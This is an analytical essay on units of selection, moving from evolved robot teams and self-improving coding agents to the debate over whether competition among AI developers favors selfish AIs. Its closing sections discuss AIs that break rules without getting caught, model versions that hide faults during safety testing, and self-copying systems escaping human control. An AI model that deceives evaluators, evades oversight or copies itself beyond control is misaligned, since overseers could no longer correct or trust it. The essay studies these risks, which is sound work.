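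A team may also do well because its members fit together, and this advantage is even easier to lose. Suppose two robots can lift a box only if both respond to the same signal, and half the robots in the population respond to red and half to blue. If the program copies a matched pair as a unit, the new pair matches too. If it copies the two robots separately and gives each copy a random partner, each new pair has a half chance of matching, the same as if the copies had come from a mismatched pair. The heritability of matching is then zero, even though the program copies every robot perfectly.

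Sharing a reward can change what the members learn or how many copies each one leaves, but it doesn't keep those copies together.

### Identical and mixed teams of robots

Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, compared four ways of evolving teams of ten small simulated robots. Each robot had a neural network with 32 connection weights, stored as a "genome" of 256 bits. The program made new teams in one of these ways:

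| Team members | Selection | How the program makes a new team |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Individual | It picks two robots by their own points, makes one genome from them, and gives it to all ten members |
| Identical | Team | It picks two teams by their total points, makes one genome from theirs, and gives it to all ten members |
| Mixed | Individual | For each of the ten places, it picks two robots by their own points and makes a new genome |
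| Mixed | Team | For each of the ten places, it picks two teams by their total points, takes a random member of each, and makes a new genome |

A robot or team with twice as many points was twice as likely to be picked. The program combined the two parents' genomes 5% of the time. It flipped each bit of a new genome with 5% probability, so about 13 bits changed per genome.

The robots collected tokens and pushed them to one side of an arena. One robot could move a small token, but a large token needed at least two. There were three tasks:

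- **Individual foraging.** The arena had six small tokens, each worth 1 point to the robot that delivered it.
- **Cooperative foraging.** The arena had four large tokens, each worth 1 point to every member of the team, including those that hadn't helped.
- **Altruistic foraging.** The arena had both kinds of token, with the same points as before. A robot that ignored the large tokens still got its share of the points for them, and could collect small ones in the meantime.

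For each task and method, Waibel and colleagues evolved 100 teams for 300 generations and repeated the experiment 20 times. They then tested the best team from each run 1,000 times.

In individual foraging, mixed teams with individual selection did best. This seems to be because this setup tested more genomes, since 100 mixed teams contain 1,000 genomes and 100 identical teams contain 100. When Waibel and colleagues equalized the number of genomes and the number of tests per genome, the advantage disappeared.

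Identical teams did best in both tasks that required cooperation. In cooperative foraging, their top scores were up to 70% higher than those of mixed teams. Mixed teams did worse partly because every robot in a team got the same points, so the scores didn't show which robots had helped. But identical teams stayed ahead even when only the carriers got points and all methods tried the same number of genomes. Waibel and colleagues suggest that a robot in a mixed team has a harder problem because it must coordinate with nine different partners that change every generation.

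Altruistic foraging produced the clearest difference in behavior. Mixed teams with individual selection collected most of the small tokens and few of the large ones. Teams from the other three methods collected a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones.

### Why identical members can't compete

In a team of robots with the same genome, one robot may collect more points than another because it started closer to a token, but selecting either one passes on the same genome. In the two-level Price equation, the within-team term is zero because the trait doesn't vary within the team.

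This also explains why individual and team selection gave similar results for identical teams. Suppose the two robots in team A get 5 points and 0, while those in team B get 3 each. A's genome has a 5 in 11 chance of being picked whether the program picks robots in proportion to their own points or teams in proportion to their totals.

The two methods would differ if the program copied only the top scorer. Individual selection would then choose A's genome, because one of A's robots has 5 points, while team selection would choose B's. Waibel and colleagues tested a milder rule, in which only the top 30% could be parents, and found no significant difference in any of the tasks.

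In one experiment, Waibel and colleagues used individual selection to evolve mixed teams, whose members differed. At first, they gave 5 points to each of the two robots that delivered a large token. After 300 generations, the robots were collecting a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones. They then gave 1 point to each of the ten team members instead. A large token was still worth 10 points to the team, but by generation 500 the robots had largely switched to small tokens and the teams' scores had fallen.

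For example, if a team delivers three large tokens, the new rule gives every member 3 points. A robot that spent its time delivering two small tokens has 5 points, so the program is more likely to copy it than the robots that delivered the large ones. As its descendants spread, the team delivers fewer large tokens and everyone's points fall.

### What "team selection" meant for the mixed teams

Mixed teams under team selection never had offspring teams. The program used a team's total to set its members' chances of becoming parents, but it picked parents separately for each of the ten places in a new team. Waibel and colleagues note that robots in the same mixed team were, on average, no more alike than robots in different teams. Team-level heritability was therefore close to zero. The earlier example of paired cooperators used the same shared-credit scheme.

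Shared credit removed the advantage of ignoring large tokens, but it also made selection inefficient. In individual foraging, a robot earns about a tenth of its team's points, and randomly chosen teammates earn the rest. If the robots don't affect each other's results, selection for a robot's own ability is only a tenth as strong as under individual selection. Mixed teams with team selection did worst at this task, which fits this explanation.

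Teams of identical agents are much closer to being units of selection. Each team grows from a single genome, the kind of bottleneck Godfrey-Smith looks for in collective reproducers, and the next team inherits whatever that genome contributed to the old team's success. We could also call this selection of genomes, each tested by running ten copies of it. Both descriptions fit the same process because every team has exactly one genome.

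The experiment left out a fifth method, copying a successful mixed team whole, which could preserve a useful division of labor, such as one robot that searches and another that carries. None of the tasks rewarded specialization, and Waibel and colleagues acknowledge that teams with different kinds of robot might do better in tasks that did. They also didn't test teams of partly related robots, which might combine variety with cooperation.

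### Agents that evolve in pairs

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats a group of coding agents as "the fundamental unit of evolution". Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it keeps an archive of agents that rewrite their own code, but its agents also learn from each other's attempts.

The system ranks every agent $i$ in the archive by

$$\text{rank score}_i = \alpha_i\sqrt{\text{nov}_i}$$

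where $\alpha_i$ is the agent's score on coding tasks and $\text{nov}_i$ is its novelty, which depends on how far the set of test tasks it can solve differs from the sets solved by the four agents most like it. The two top-ranked agents become parents. The square root limits the influence of novelty, but novelty can still decide the outcome:

| Agent | Score | Novelty | Rank score |
|---|---|---|---|
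| A | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.120 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.150 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.160 |

In this invented example, B and C become the parents, although A solves the most tasks.

The system then collects each parent's code changes so far, its attempt at a task it had failed, the log of that attempt, and the result. Both parents get the whole collection. Each one uses it to decide what to improve and writes a modified version of its own code. The system tests the two new agents and adds each one to the archive separately if it runs and can do basic coding.

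On SWE-bench Verified, the new system's best agent solved 71.0% of tasks, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents. On Polyglot, the figures were 88.3% and 68.3%. Weng and colleagues counted 17 earlier agents that had contributed to the new system's best agent on SWE-bench Verified, and 9 for the comparison system. The new system's best agent had eight of the nine tools they identified as important, while the comparison system's had five. The comparison system had discovered the other four, but in branches that didn't lead to its best agent.

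The two systems also choose parents differently, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from sharing. In a smaller but more direct test, Weng and colleagues put a bug into an agent's code and paired the agent with a healthy one. Fixing the bug took 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 5 when the faulty agent worked alone.

### Two parents are not a group

The system selects individual agents rather than groups, although sharing experience clearly seems useful. It ranks agents one at a time and never scores a pair. Each parent pair produces one offspring pair, unless a new agent fails the basic checks, so pairs can hardly differ in fitness. The offspring don't stay together either. In the next round, one of them might be paired with an agent from ten rounds earlier.

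Each new agent is more accurately described as having two parents, one that supplies most of its code and another that supplies some useful lessons. Sharing these lessons lets discoveries from separate lineages come together in one agent, as sexual reproduction does for mutations. It also helps explain the 17 ancestors. If every agent has one parent, its ancestors form a single line, but if two agents contribute at each step, the number of ancestors can grow much faster. The count is therefore good evidence of wider inheritance, but little evidence for or against selection between groups.

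*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim that the group is the evolutionary unit, but classifies the system with others in which agents explore separately and share what they learn. This classification describes the algorithm better than the claim does.

To select groups, the system would have to store each pair as a unit, compare pairs by their joint results, and build new pairs from both members of successful pairs. A pair whose members taught each other well could then leave more offspring pairs than a pair of better coders who taught each other nothing.

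### Colonies that share their parameters

Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2026), in *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection*, come closer to this by scoring whole groups. Their simulated agents move around a plane and need resources to live, but moving uses resources up. An agent can graze, which works only if it moves more slowly than average. When two agents touch, resources flow from the richer one to the poorer one.

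All the agents in a group share nearly half of the parameters of the network that controls them, but each agent has its own 40-by-40 table of connections within it. The agents also share a "mutation operator", a small network that determines how offspring differ from their parents.

Within a group, agents reproduce if they keep their resources above one threshold for long enough, and die if their resources stay below a lower one. An offspring inherits its parent's table of connections, altered by the mutation operator. So there is selection among the agents in each group.

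At the same time, the program compares 50 groups. A group's score is the total resources its members gain by grazing minus what they use up, plus a small bonus for the ages they reach. Resources passed between agents don't count, because one agent's gain is another's loss. The program uses these scores to choose new shared parameters and repeats the process for 2,000 generations.

Groups evolved in which some agents mainly grazed while others mainly took resources from their neighbors. Individuals switched between the two roles, but the proportions in a mature group stayed roughly stable. Exchange became more common over the generations even though it did not count toward the group's score. When Chaturvedi and colleagues replaced the evolved mutation operator with random changes, groups did only slightly worse. When they also replaced the evolved shared parameters with random ones, the groups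 gained almost nothing. Most of the inherited benefit therefore came from the parameters that controlled behavior.

The connections that succeed within a group don't pass to later groups. Every trial starts with five agents whose connections are random, so selection among individuals starts again. Only the shared parameters carry over, much as an animal can pass on mutations in its germ line but not those in its other cells.

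Selection acts on differences between groups in each generation, but this is not a clear case of group selection because successful groups don't have offspring groups of their own. The program uses CMA-ES, the method discussed earlier that combines many candidates into one new center. It draws the next 50 groups from around that center, so they all have the same parents.

Chaturvedi and colleagues also didn't show that selection between groups was necessary for the two roles to appear. Comparing evolved parameters with random ones shows only that evolution helped. A better comparison would let the shared parameters evolve for just as long through the births and deaths of individuals.

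### Can a whole population be selected?

A single population can't be selected, even if its members compete and its average score rises, because selection needs differences between populations to act on. If we apply the Price equation with populations as the individuals, the covariance is zero, just as it is for a single policy.

Running several populations isn't enough for selection among populations either. Waibel and colleagues ran each method 20 times, but these runs were repeated experiments. No run became the starting point for another, so a run that did unusually well had no more descendants than the rest.

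An engineer could easily set up selection among whole training runs. Suppose four populations of eight agents train separately, each with a different rule for how much to change an agent's hyperparameters when copying it. Every day, the program deletes the worst population and replaces it with a copy of the best, including all eight agents and the rule. The populations vary, reproduce and pass on their differences.

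Copying all eight agents can preserve traits that no single agent has. One population might contain different strategies, while another contains eight versions of the same strategy. If variety leads to better results later, it could spread across populations. If the program instead filled the new population with eight copies of the best agent, it would pass on that agent's skill and the rule for altering copies but lose the variety.

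The timing of the comparison also affects which population is selected. Suppose the uniform population averages 70 today and 71 tomorrow, while the varied one averages 66 today and 78 tomorrow. A program that compares them today will copy the uniform population, but it would copy the varied one if it waited a day. With only four populations, luck will also have a large effect, and each extra population requires as much training as the first.

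### Competition between AI developers

A much larger version of this competition may be taking place between companies. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that AIs from rival developers will meet Lewontin's conditions, and that some designs will spread at the expense of others because companies with less capable AIs will copy better ones.

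Hendrycks then argues that natural selection tends to favor selfish behavior, so the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options and may earn more money, so other companies imitate it. Even if some developers built altruistic AIs, less altruistic ones would outcompete them. This could happen quickly, because many generations of AIs could pass in the time humans take to produce one.

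The argument is about selection among AIs within one large population. The population as a whole is not selected, because there is no other population of AIs for it to compete against. What spreads may be a training method rather than an AI, since a company can copy a rival's method without copying its weights.

### The comparison with domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too easy to meet. They use Godfrey-Smith's account to argue that AI development is a marginal case of Darwinian evolution, for three reasons. Developers borrow ideas from many sources, which tangles lines of descent. New systems may differ from old ones by large leaps rather than small changes. Human designers also have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, whereas mutations are random.

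They think domestication is a better comparison. Dogs also met Lewontin's conditions, but people decided which ones bred and often preferred the docile ones. Genes for docility spread because they helped dogs reproduce under human control. We could call those genes "selfish" in Dawkins's sense, but they didn't make the dogs selfish. Similarly, fierce competition between AI companies could favor obedient AIs if customers want obedience.

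But customers can reward only what they can see. Suppose AI A completes 90 jobs out of 100 and breaks its customer's rules in two of them, while AI B completes 85 and breaks none. If customers don't notice the violations, they will prefer A. If they do notice, and each violation cancels out the value of ten completed jobs, A is worth only 70 jobs to them and they will prefer B.

Boudry and Friederich accept part of Hendrycks's argument. They agree that superintelligent AIs could evolve to be selfish and very dangerous if they went "feral", reproducing and competing without human control.

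### Can breeders keep control?

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a similar distinction in a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI". As Boudry explains in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Boudry equates the first with domestication and the second with going feral.

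They are less confident than Boudry that breeders will keep control. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarizes two of their reasons. Animal breeders made their animals easier to control, or at least no harder, whereas developers select AIs for intelligence, which may make them better at deceiving people. If control over reproduction is imperfect, selection will strongly favor whatever escapes that control, just as antibiotic use selects for resistant bacteria.

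In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that developers will have to judge complex AIs by their behavior, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. Suppose an AI fails dangerously in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, so selection based on that test can do little to remove it. Ten million conversations after release would then produce about 1,000 failures.

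Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals by their behavior and appearance, without understanding genetics. Their success shows that domestication can work without such understanding, but not that it is safe when one rare failure could do enormous damage. Boudry agrees that judging AIs this way carries some risk.

Boudry's stronger argument is that deception by a deployed language model doesn't affect how many copies of the model are made. A gene for deceptive markings on a moth spreads because the markings fool predators, whereas a chatbot that deceives a user usually isn't copied more as a result. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler as saying that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive.

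This is right about most conversations after release, but deception could affect copying earlier. Suppose a developer tests several versions of a model and builds the next one from the version that seems safest. A version that hides its faults during testing may then be chosen over an honest one. The developer would have selected for deception despite having full control over copying. The trait spreads only if the next model inherits it.

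Escape from control would require more than one copy. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say this copying isn't yet a result of evolution but could make uncontrolled evolution possible. For selection to act, the copies would also have to meet Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases because the viruses multiply without a source of new variation.

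### Natural selection, artificial selection or design?

Selection by developers is artificial selection when they compare existing models and build on the ones they prefer. It can still meet Lewontin's conditions.

Competition in the market is closer to natural selection. As customers each choose a product, a type of AI can spread even if nobody chose that overall result and most developers would rather avoid it. Hendrycks worries mainly about this kind of pressure, whereas the comparison with domestication fits best when developers can afford to turn down a profitable model they consider unsafe.

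Much of the change in AI may come from design rather than selection, as when engineers train a new model from scratch with a better method that they worked out themselves. Even if the old model taught them something, the new one is not its offspring, just as a new bridge is not the offspring of one whose collapse taught engineers to build better. If we do count the new model as the old one's descendant, the improvement falls under transmission in the Price equation.

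These processes can all occur in the same company, so calling AI development "natural" or "artificial" doesn't tell us which traits will spread. We need to know which models developers build on, what those models pass on, and whether anything can make copies without a person's approval. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators will need measurable thresholds before they can use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems. Regulators could usefully count the working copies of a system that no developer decided to make, and check whether any of those copies have made more.
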